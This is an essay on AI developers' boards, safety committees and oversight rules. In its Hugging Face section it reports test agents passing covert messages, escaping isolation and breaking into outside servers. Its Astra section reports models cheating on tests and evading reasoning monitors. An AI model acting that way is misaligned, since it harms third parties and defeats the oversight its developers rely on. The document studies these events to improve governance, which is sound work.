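Powell McCormick had been a partner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and is married to a Republican senator. Meta announced her appointment on 11 April 2025. Three days later the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman Trump had chosen, took Meta to trial to try to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The government did not drop the case despite Meta's two well-connected directors, but Meta won in court in November.

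Powell McCormick left the board in December, and in January 2026 Meta made her its president, to work with governments and investors on building and financing its data centres. Trump publicly congratulated Zuckerberg on the choice. Like Cuéllar at Anthropic, she moved from overseeing managers to being one of them, and the same worry about future jobs applies. But the new role suits her skills much better than a director's did, because using government contacts to help a company get things done is an executive's work.

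#### Liddell and Bernanke at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Liddell was joining its board, and stressed his three decades in senior technology, finance and government jobs. His years as a finance chief prepared him well to oversee the accounts of a company about to go public. His time in the White House attracted more attention, because Anthropic was then arguing with the Pentagon about what the armed forces could use its models for.

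If the trustees hoped Liddell would calm the dispute, the results were disappointing. Two weeks after the announcement, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In June the company temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models after a clash with the administration over cybersecurity, according to 杨 in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, an article on the Chinese finance site Wallstreetcn. Access to Fable returned at the start of July. Liddell may have helped behind the scenes to end the June dispute quickly, or to keep either dispute from getting worse, but outsiders can't tell.

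Bernanke joined Anthropic's trust on 9 July. He said that AI could lead to a wide range of outcomes, depending partly on the institutions people built around it. Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company anticipate advanced AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Dario Amodei has predicted that AI could replace up to half of white-collar work within a few years, so the company has good reason to want an economist's advice.

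Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called the appointment a deliberate signal and noted that critics still questioned the trust itself. Wallstreetcn suggested that Anthropic wanted to show investors that its governance was sound before it sold shares. Both readings are plausible, but the trustees elect their own successors and had their own reasons for wanting Bernanke.

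Bernanke gained oversight experience running the Federal Reserve, whose staff examine powerful banks that would prefer less scrutiny. But in March 2007, despite being a leading expert on financial crises and having better information than almost anyone, he told Congress that the trouble in subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained. The worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed. He then led the response with great skill, which is relevant to a body that may one day have to act in an emergency.

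In January 2026 he joined other former heads of the Federal Reserve in condemning a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, its chairman at the time. His stance makes him more credible as an independent trustee but less useful to Anthropic in its disputes with the White House.

### Does a company in dispute with its government need such directors?

The best argument for appointing politically connected directors is that governments now have great power over AI developers. Officials can restrict a model's sale or cancel a contract, and if a board misjudges them, the company could lose its freedom to set its own safety rules. Before the board votes, a director who has worked in the White House can tell colleagues how officials are likely to react. Officials may also speak more openly to a voting director than to a lobbyist.

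The cases above support this defence only weakly, since neither Meta nor Anthropic avoided a confrontation. Executives and advisers can also provide most of the help a company needs with governments, without taking up one of the board's few votes. Someone who knows how officials think is worth hearing from at every meeting, but they could attend as a non-voting observer.

A connected director can also bring political pressure into the boardroom. If officials demand that a company remove a safeguard, a director whose standing in Washington depends on their goodwill may argue for giving way and sincerely believe that this is the realistic course. The rest of the board would find it hard to tell whether she was only reporting the government's position or also agreed with it. There is no public evidence that Nakasone or Liddell has done this. The risk is greatest at a company whose connected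 directors all belong to the same political camp, as Meta's did in 2025. Such a company also has the most to lose if that camp loses the next election.

### What a famous resignation can do

Directors who cannot win a vote can still threaten to resign, and fame makes that threat stronger. If Bernanke left Anthropic's trust and said that the company was ignoring a danger, newspapers around the world would report it the same day, and investors and governments would want to know why. A little-known trustee with the same complaint might struggle to get anyone's attention. Famous people also have less need for the fees or the company's approval. On this view, appointing a famous person gives the public a kind of guarantee, because that person has the power to embarrass the company badly.

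The guarantee works only if the director notices the danger and is willing to say so. Noticing it takes expertise or a trusted source inside the company. Shultz had a source there from his own family but did not believe him. Prominent people may also find it especially hard to admit that they vouched for something dangerous.

Fich and Shivdasani found that busy directors were more likely to leave after a company performed badly. Leaving protects the director's reputation, but the public learns little from a resignation without a stated reason. When Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board in May 2026, outsiders learned only that the trust had lost its majority.

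American securities rules help a little by requiring a listed company to describe publicly any disagreement about its operations, policies or practices that causes a director to resign. This rule has applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading, but it does not apply to OpenAI, which has not listed its shares. The rule does not mention trustees, so if Bernanke left, Anthropic apparently would not have to explain why. The trust could promise to publish a departing trustee's reasons in the trustee's own words.

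## Who may sit on a board's safety committee, and what can it stop?

A director who resigns in protest usually warns the public only after the board has failed. To address problems earlier, governments have begun to ask for safety committees, groups of directors who oversee the risks of a company's AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both have one. The rules for these committees cover their tasks in some detail but include little about what the members should know.

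### What the accord, the states and the EU ask for

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document in which they promise four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists them. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or gaining access they shouldn't have. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor will assess the same controls. An independent board committee will oversee the internal teams and the auditors and receive their reports.

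The law firm's summary includes no definition of independence, no qualifications for members and no power to stop a model. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could fill such a committee with directors whom he alone elects, and they could keep the promise just by reading reports. Nobody can enforce the accord directly, and it suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public, so it might act against a signatory that never created a committee. It would have much more trouble acting against a signatory whose committee met twice a year and understood little.

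The conditions that Delaware and California set for OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 bind only OpenAI, but they give its safety committee real power. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and a contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the safety and security actions of OpenAI Group. The committee can demand precautions, and it can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow, such as the release of a model that scored just under the threshold for helping with cyberattacks.

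The memorandum is looser about who sits on the committee. The chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the Group's board, but the other members may sit on both boards, and in 2025 they all did, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Most of the Group's directors must be independent, but the Group's board itself decides whether a director has a relationship that could compromise their judgement. The memorandum doesn't require any committee member to know anything about AI. It names only Kolter and Attorney General Rob Bonta, as Fortune (2025) noted, but it guarantees Kolter the chair only at the time of the restructuring.

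At least two Foundation directors, including the chair, had to be off the Group's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met that condition with seven weeks to spare. He may not fit California's wording, which calls for a "current" Foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board, because he was not a director when OpenAI signed. Bonta may well accept him anyway, since a director who never joined the Group's board is at least as detached from it as one who has just left.

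Both states can go to court over these conditions. OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would settle its disputes with California, and it cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. The memorandum also schedules meetings with the attorney general's office, twice a year for the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee and every quarter for the Group's senior managers, but none for the safety committee.

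The European Union's rules cover more companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter calls for a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body to oversee these risks. A smaller company may give the job to a single director. Under the code, at least one senior executive who does not run research or products must also monitor risk, and the board must ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

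The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not define what makes a safety committee independent or require its members to have any particular knowledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. The fines are for breaking the EU's AI Act, not the code, so Meta can be fined too, and any company could argue that it had met its duties without a committee.

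### The audit committee after Enron

American law has dealt with a similar problem in accounting. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had an audit committee of well-regarded outsiders. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. Enron was also paying another member, the former British minister John Wakeham, $6,000 a month as a consultant. In 1999 the auditors told the committee that some of Enron's accounting was high-risk. A Senate investigation later found that no director had objected, asked for a second opinion or demanded a more cautious approach.

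Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars members of a listed company's audit committee from accepting any consulting or advisory fee from the company. This rule is stricter than the ordinary independence test and applies even to controlled companies. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, and must give employees a way to report accounting concerns anonymously. The stock exchanges generally require at least three members, all able to read financial statements, though the NYSE gives new members some time to learn.

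The Act does not require a company to put an expert on the committee, but the company must disclose whether it has one and, if not, explain why. The SEC, which wrote the detailed rules in 2003, defined a financial expert as someone who understands accounting principles, can judge how a company applies them, and knows how internal controls and audit committees work. The person must also have prepared, audited or analysed accounts about as complex as the company's, or supervised people who did. The SEC had first proposed a narrower definition that centred on accounting, but companies complained that too few people would meet it. The supervision route let in many retired chief executives. The SEC also said that being named as the expert brings no extra liability, since few people would otherwise agree to be named.

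Research suggests the narrower definition was better. Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu (2005) examined how share prices reacted when American companies appointed 702 outside directors to audit committees between 1993 and 2002. Prices rose for directors with accounting expertise but did not react to those with expertise only in the broader sense. The rise occurred only at companies that already had fairly strong governance.

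Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha (2005) compared 159 companies that had to correct their published earnings with similar companies that did not. The independence of the board and the audit committee made no difference. Companies with an independent financial expert on either body were less likely to have to correct their earnings, while those whose chief executive came from the founding family were more likely to.

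Agrawal and Chadha's study is more useful for AI safety than most research on directors because it looks at corrections, which show that a company got its facts wrong regardless of how its share price moved. But both studies look mainly at companies that chose experts before the law encouraged them to, so the experts may not have caused the difference. And an expert chaired Enron's audit committee, which did not prevent the company's accounting fraud.

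The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed who sat on boards. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang (2009) found that after it passed, new directors were more likely to be financial experts, committees met more often, and directors' pay rose. Companies could recruit these experts from thousands of retired finance chiefs and auditors in the United States, but far fewer people have tested an advanced AI model.

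| Rule | Whom it binds | Independence | Skill | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 2026 | The six companies that signed | No definition | No requirement | Nobody directly |
| States' conditions for OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | The committee's chair stays off the Group's board | No requirement | The two attorneys general, through the courts |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Developers that sign it | No definition for the committee | No requirement | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
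| Audit committee rules, 2002–2003 | Companies listed in the United States | No fees except for board work, no affiliation with the company | All members can read accounts, and the company discloses whether one is an expert | The SEC and the stock exchanges |

### What an AI safety version would say

A rule modelled on the one for audit committees would require every member of the safety committee to be able to read a system card and follow how the results support the conclusions. It would also require the company to disclose whether any member was a safety expert. If the definition followed the SEC's for financial experts, a safety expert would be someone who understands how developers train, test and secure advanced models, can judge whether a set of tests justifies a claim of safety, and has run or reviewed such tests on models of similar capability.

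OpenAI could name Kolter and Christiano. Anthropic would have to say it had nobody and explain why, which would at least make the trustees defend their choices in public. The SEC's experience shows why supervising people who test models shouldn't be enough to qualify. By that standard, Bret Taylor would probably qualify, because his company Sierra employs engineers who build and test customer-service agents.

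The comparison with accounting has limits. Accountants have agreed standards and licensed auditors, and their mistakes often surface later as corrections. A financial expert can ask whether the company followed the rules, but a safety expert often has to work out what the rules should be. A safety expert's knowledge would also have to be up to date, whereas the SEC's definition of a financial expert doesn't require recent experience because accounting changes slowly.

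Meta has already had to apply a skill test to a board committee that did not oversee finances. When the company, then called Facebook, settled privacy charges with the Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion in 2019, it had to create an independent privacy committee on its board. Members had to be able to understand privacy policies and procedures, and removing one took a supermajority, so that Zuckerberg could not easily dismiss a critic. In 2023 the commission accused Meta of failing to comply with the order, partly because an outside assessor had found gaps in its privacy programme. Meta rejected the accusation. Even if the committee's members were qualified and hard to remove, the company's compliance was still in dispute.

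### OpenAI's committee

When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Sam Altman led it with Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Its other members included the company's chief scientist and its heads of security, preparedness and alignment science, according to CIO Dive, so much of the committee would have been overseeing its own work. That September OpenAI turned it into a committee of outside directors, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone as members. Christiano joined in September 2026. Its members now include two AI researchers, a former head of the National Security Agency and a lawyer, so the committee has more relevant expertise than any of the rules require.

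The committee's role in releases is less clear. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release. The committee would also have regular contact with safety and security staff. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the committee "provides oversight". Сизов, however, reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model.

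Whether a committee must approve releases or can only object to them matters when it is busy or poorly informed. If its approval is required, a model is held back until members are satisfied, whereas a committee that can only object has to notice a problem in time. The phrase "effective approval right" suggests that approval is required, but the contract containing that right is not public, and neither is any definition of a safety and security decision.

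Kolter gave the best evidence that the committee uses its power when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said it had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its questions before final review had held up others. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. His testimony partly answers the consumer advocate Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business. But Kolter did not make clear which models the committee had delayed, for how long, or why. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything that would have seriously hurt the business.

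The committee's weakest point is probably staffing. Its members all have other jobs or commitments, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone employed to help them oversee the business. Taylor testified that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". But the memorandum entitles the Foundation to use the Group's staff, technology and research free of charge, as far as its mission reasonably requires. If Kolter asked for ten engineers to rerun safety tests and the Group refused, the Foundation's board would make the final decision, though most of its members also sit on the Group's board.

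### Anthropic's committee of two

Anthropic's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell when the company filed for its listing in October 2026, according to KSL. Between them they have experience with regulated products and audits but none in AI research.

A committee of two is fragile. If Narasimhan stepped aside from a decision about biology because of his job at Novartis, Liddell would decide alone. The stock exchanges' usual rule would not allow an audit committee that small.

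KSL lists the committee's members but not its powers. Unless the board has given them a veto, Narasimhan and Liddell would need their fellow directors' support to stop a release. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy decided whether safeguards were good enough, and told the board and the trust before going ahead. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. More information should follow, because the SEC requires listed companies to describe each year how their boards oversee risk.

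### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing, with reduced safeguards, how well its models could exploit software flaws. The tests ran on computers that were supposed to be isolated, and the agents were meant to work separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents began leaving one another messages in an internal store of software packages, found a way onto the internet, and from 11 July ran commands on Hugging Face's servers while looking for answers to their test.

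Staff had several warnings. One team saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store, and within days staff had rebuilt it and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board. If so, they could not have told the committee about it.

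After OpenAI admitted its part, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Little else is on record about what the committee did. In its account, published in August, OpenAI credits the security firm CrowdStrike and mentions a separate investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, but does not mention the committee. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard of the earlier warnings, whether anyone consulted it before the tests restarted, or what it asked for afterwards.

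The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which would not have helped even if it had been well informed, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. The memorandum also covers "model development", which probably lets the committee order changes to internal testing, but there is no public example of such an order.

Directors cannot respond quickly enough to stop an attack in progress. Under OpenAI's new procedures, staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A committee can, however, decide beforehand which safeguards every test must have. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not run on these tests. The company later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day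 before the break-in. A director with oversight skill and very little knowledge of AI could have asked in the spring whether the monitors covered every internal test and insisted on a list of exceptions, which might have prevented the break-in.

### Astra and its successor

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was even better at finding security flaws, though it was not involved in the break-in. In August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had slowed its work while it strengthened its safeguards. It had paused some training for two weeks and did not restart its largest run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, classed Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. It also concluded that the safeguards were good enough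 for release, which began two days later.

If the committee has the final say on releases, it must have approved Astra or at least not blocked it. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, mentions the committee. Both attribute the pauses, the restart and the judgement that Astra was safe enough to the company, without identifying who inside OpenAI made these decisions. Kolter was the committee's only AI researcher when the release began, as Christiano joined six days later.

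The committee had difficult evidence to weigh. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest hacking tasks from the July test, with tempting chances to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. An expert would want to know whether Astra had realised it was being tested, and Kolter, who is well qualified to ask, may have done so.

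The committee also lacked an agreed standard. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but had not done so when it placed Astra at that level. The group argues that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework, so the committee shares responsibility for the gap. Directors can refuse a release much more easily if they have already written down their grounds for refusing.

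On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its tasks and telling users accurately what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision, which he called "seemingly unilateral", but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

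The public evidence suggests that this was management's decision. Kolter and Christiano may have pressed for it, or management may have dropped the model before the committee had to consider it. The committee could still be useful in the second case, because managers who expect two AI researchers to question a weak safety case have a reason to withdraw the model themselves. Few or no formal refusals could therefore mean either that a committee deters weak safety cases or that it never looks closely.

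Audit committees partly address this problem by publishing a short annual statement that they have reviewed the accounts and discussed them with the auditor. OpenAI's committee could publish a similar statement with each major model, covering when it saw the test results, whether it asked for changes and whether any member disagreed. None of this would reveal technical secrets. Not For Private Gain has asked the Group to disclose how the committee used its powers in the Group's first annual report on its mission, which was due about a year after the restructuring.

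The accord's outside auditors could also help the committee, depending on whom they work for. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which will study its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI said the work supports its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the four, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. Under the audit rules, the committee would choose such assessors, pay them and hear from them directly.

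The states may learn more than any voluntary report would reveal. California sued OpenAI in November, and Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can demand internal documents, which might include the committee's minutes from the weeks before the break-in.

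## How can a company weigh the three qualities when it fills its seats?

The rules for safety committees leave the choice of members almost entirely to the people who appoint them. Those people have to compare candidates with different strengths, and may be tempted to add up each candidate's scores.

### Why adding up scores misleads

Suppose an AI developer has one empty seat and three candidates: a former government official, an AI safety researcher and a former chair of a large company's audit committee. The nominating committee scores each from 0 to 10.

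| Candidate | Neutrality | Expertise | Oversight skill | Prominence | Total | Total without prominence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former official | 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| Safety researcher | 6 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 22 | 21 |
| Former audit chair | 8 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 23 | 21 |

The official wins by a point. Without prominence, the official comes last by seven points and the other two tie.

By using one scale for all three qualities, the committee has assumed that a point of prominence is worth as much as a point of expertise or neutrality. If it is worth *w* points instead, the official scores 14 + 10*w* and the audit chair 21 + 2*w*, so the official wins only if *w* is more than seven-eighths. A committee that thought prominence half as useful as the other qualities would pick the audit chair.

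Adding the scores also lets a strength in one quality offset a weakness in another. The official's fame makes up for a score of 2 for expertise, although fame doesn't help a director understand a safety report. *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024) adopts a better model from management research, in which an effective director combines independence, expertise, motivation and enough time. Someone who has the first three but sits on fifteen boards may still lack the time to be useful to all of them.

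Finally, the totals don't reflect who is already on the board. A third audit chair adds little to a board that has two, while a first AI researcher may add a great deal. The search firm Korn Ferry told Fortune (2023) that boards now consider how a candidate's skills balance those of the other directors.

### Choosing a group

In a second invented example, four outside directors receive a safety report with a serious flaw, and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing it. The chance that all four miss it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the chance that at least one notices is about 34%.

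If an expert with a 60% chance of noticing the flaw replaces one of them, the chance that all four miss it falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 29%, and the chance that someone notices rises to 71%. If the expert has a conflict of interest that halves the chance of speaking up, the board hears about the flaw 49% of the time. The conflict removes much of the gain, but the board is still more likely to hear about the flaw than with four neutral laymen.

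These figures assume that the directors judge separately, and they change if the other three directors leave the report entirely to the expert. Shapira and Nili warn of "authority bias", the tendency to trust people who seem to know more. Several people they interviewed had seen boards rely too much on a director who was a cybersecurity expert.

| Who reads the report | Everyone judges separately | The others leave it to the expert |
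|---|---|---|
| Four laymen | 34% | – |
| Three laymen and a neutral expert | 71% | 60% |
| Three laymen and an expert with a conflict | 49% | 30% |

An expert whom everybody trusts but who has a conflict of interest is slightly worse than no expert. Experts who trained together can do similar damage through the assumptions they share.

The example also assumes that the board acts whenever it knows about the flaw. Suppose instead that it acts only 40% of the time, or 80% if one of its members is good at getting boards to act. With either the neutral expert or this skilled colleague, but not both, the board notices the flaw and acts on it about 28% of the time. With both, it does so 57% of the time. Each doubles the value of the other, an effect that adding up scores misses.

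A company should start from the tasks its board must do and check that at least one director can do each of them well. Neutrality works best as a minimum requirement. A candidate fails it if their conflict of interest covers most of what the board decides, such as how fast to release models. A narrower conflict need not rule them out if they step aside when it arises and the other directors still read the reports themselves. Prominence should count only if the company can name a task that requires it, such as telling the board how a defence ministry would react to a decision.

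By this method, the best of the three candidates in the first example depends on who is already on the board. A board without an AI researcher should take the safety researcher, and a board with two researchers but nobody who can run an inquiry should take the audit chair. A board should take the official only if it already has both kinds of director and needs help with governments that an adviser could not provide. Anthropic has no AI researcher among its outside directors, so by this method it should choose one for its seventh seat.

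### Three objections

One objection to specialists is that they may have little to say outside their field. Shapira and Nili report that large American companies added 199 directors with cybersecurity expertise between 2019 and 2022. One recruiter told them that some specialists get nervous when the discussion turns to other subjects. A search firm warned companies that a director recruited only for sustainability expertise would probably end up isolated. Shapira and Nili also cite a recurring finding that boards with more varied skills do not perform better, perhaps because their members have too little in common to communicate well.

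Those studies mostly measure financial performance, and some of the specialists in them dealt with subjects that rarely came up. Shapira and Nili think specialists are more useful when their subject is central to the business, as aircraft safety is to Boeing's. Safety tests come up whenever an AI developer plans a release, so a director who understands them would have plenty to do. A second specialist would further reduce the risk of isolation.

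Small boards also have too few seats to cover everything. In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, Karnofsky says he thinks even ten members is a lot, because larger meetings become unproductive. At Anthropic, a handful of outside directors have to cover AI, security, regulated industries, finance and law, so some must cover two subjects. Advisers can fill the remaining gaps if someone on the board can tell good advice from bad.

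The third objection is the most serious, because no combination of skills makes directors brave. Holden Karnofsky, a former director of OpenAI, suggests testing whether a director would get the chief executive replaced if, and only if, that would serve the organisation's mission. He thinks boards should exclude both people who can't be imagined causing conflict and people who are comfortable only when they are causing it.

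A nominating committee can't measure a candidate's willingness to stand up to a chief executive, but it can look for evidence. It could ask former colleagues when the candidate last opposed a chief executive, how the candidate prepared and what happened next. Someone who has sat on six boards without ever dissenting may have had little reason to, but the committee should find out whether that was why.

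### Directors who don't know what their job is

Karnofsky thinks nonprofit boards work badly because their members have great power, little time, unclear responsibilities and nobody to answer to. He has asked many prospective directors basic questions, such as when to defer to a chief executive, and most had no answer. He thinks such boards often choose celebrities, who have little time for the job, or people who can raise money. He also advises against choosing narrow experts, except when the board needs an independent view of a technical subject to judge the chief executive. The board of an AI developer fits that exception well.

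His remedies are mostly simple. The board should decide which director is responsible for what, review the chief executive regularly, and schedule time without employees at every meeting, so that nobody has to ask for it. One director should have the job of talking to staff in confidence.

He quotes a traffic-light rule from Reid Hoffman, also a former OpenAI director. When the light is green, the chief executive decides and the board advises. When it is red, the board knows it needs a new chief executive. Yellow means the directors have doubts, and Hoffman says they must agree on how long the yellow light will last and what will end it. OpenAI's directors seem not to have done this before they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, since there is no sign that they gave him a list of changes to make or a date for reviewing them.

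Karnofsky has seen some of these remedies in use. He says it has helped somewhat when directors talk to staff, and that reviews of chief executives are useful even though employees are often reluctant to be frank. He knows of no method for reviewing directors that has a good record. These are his impressions from experience, without named cases, and he guesses that only about half of what he says applies to for-profit companies.

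A reader of *Nonprofit boards are weird* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that boards are not the only check on chief executives, because large funders can investigate them too. But Microsoft, the largest funder of OpenAI in 2023, helped reinstate OpenAI's chief executive.

### Directors with more time and their own staff

The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon think typical outside directors are "thinly informed", short of resources and not strongly motivated. They cite JPMorgan Chase, whose revenue grew from $1.8 billion in 1976 to $115.6 billion in 2019 while its board shrank from 24 members to about a dozen. In 2012 the bank lost around $6.2 billion on trades that its board had failed to control.

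Gilson and Gordon (2020), in *Board 3.0*, propose that listed companies borrow from private equity firms, which buy whole companies and later sell them. These firms give each company a board of about six, including people from the firm who work closely with management. The board sometimes meets weekly and can use the firm's analysts. The firm may spend thousands of hours a year monitoring one company. Under Board 3.0, a listed company would keep its ordinary outside directors and add a few who devote much more time to the job. The new directors would be in mid-career and serve limited terms. They would have their own analysis office and could hire consultants.

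Private equity firms have tried most of this, and Gilson and Gordon credit it with higher productivity and returns that beat the market. But private equity directors work for the owners, which can harm everyone else. Atul Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that private equity ownership raised deaths among short-stay patients at American nursing homes by about 11%. Board 3.0 was still only an option for listed companies when Gilson and Gordon presented it at a conference in May 2021 (ECGI, *Board 3.0*, 2021), and their article named no listed company that had adopted the whole model.

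The time, staff and limited terms would all help directors who oversee AI safety. Gilson and Gordon also want to pay the new directors mainly in long-term stock, because they designed Board 3.0 largely to help companies judge their business strategy and answer investors who attack it. An AI developer should not copy this pay plan, since a director with a large stockholding would have more reason to approve an early release. Anthropic already plans to pay its outside directors about three-quarters of their fees in stock, while Gilson and Gordon describe half as common.

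A company can also give ordinary directors a staff without adopting the rest of the model. Kobi Kastiel and Yaron Nili argue that directors who pass every independence test still depend on management if they lack time, resources and information, according to LexBlog's *How independent are independent directors* (2017). The closest test of this approach is in American mutual funds. Since 2004 the SEC has in effect required most of them to let their independent directors hire their own employees. Most fund boards seem to have relied on outside lawyers instead, so there is little evidence of what a permanent staff achieves.

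The cost would hardly matter to a leading AI developer. Ten researchers paid $2 million each would cost $20 million a year, or about 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A bigger problem is that management might treat the researchers as spies and stop talking openly to them.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work, and they normally report to the board as well as to the managers they check. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains how this helps part-time directors, who otherwise depend on what executives tell them. The head of internal audit tells directors how far to trust the head of risk's report on how dangerous things are.

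Schuett would have an AI developer's auditors check which tests the company leaves out, whether the people who build a model also judge its test results, and whether staff follow the company's safety policy or only complete the required paperwork. Employees could also take concerns to the auditors in confidence.

Most large listed companies have internal auditors, and studies that Schuett cites link them to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. The best-known success was at WorldCom, an American telephone company. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had hidden about $3.8 billion in expenses. The finance chief, who was responsible for the fraud and was one of her bosses, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chairman of the board's audit committee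 instead, and the fraud came out within weeks.

Cooper's position also shows that senior managers can capture the auditors, a weakness that Schuett acknowledges. The other two are that audits slow a company down and that auditors are only useful if they can spot a problem. Few auditors know how to test an AI model.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests ways around the shortage. Auditors can examine a model itself, the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, or the company's decision-making. Examining models takes the scarcest skills, and the results go out of date fastest. Ordinary auditors already know much of what they need to check systems and decisions. The paper notes that developers have released a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of models would miss most releases,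 but an annual audit of decision-making might be enough. It also suggests that a permanent head of audit could bring in outside specialists, which limits how many people see the company's secrets.

Ordinary auditors could, for example, have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Schuett saw no public sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking the developers' wider governance, as opposed to particular models. The internal teams promised in the White House accord could fill this role if they answer to directors as well as management. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have internal auditors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected, so Anthropic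 can apparently decide for itself.

### Letting outsiders nominate directors

Directors tend to be loyal to whoever chose them, and those who joined under the current chief executive monitor less effectively. Boards with more of these directors are also more likely to approve the investments the chief executive recommends, according to a research summary from the CFA Institute (2015), a body for investment professionals. A board that approves investments too readily may well do the same with release plans.

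Requiring a company to add independent directors doesn't ensure neutrality if the company still picks them. In 2018 the SEC accused Elon Musk of misleading investors, and Tesla agreed to appoint two new independent directors as part of the settlement. One of them was Larry Ellison of Oracle, who had told investors weeks earlier that he was a very close friend of Musk. He also owned about three million Tesla shares.

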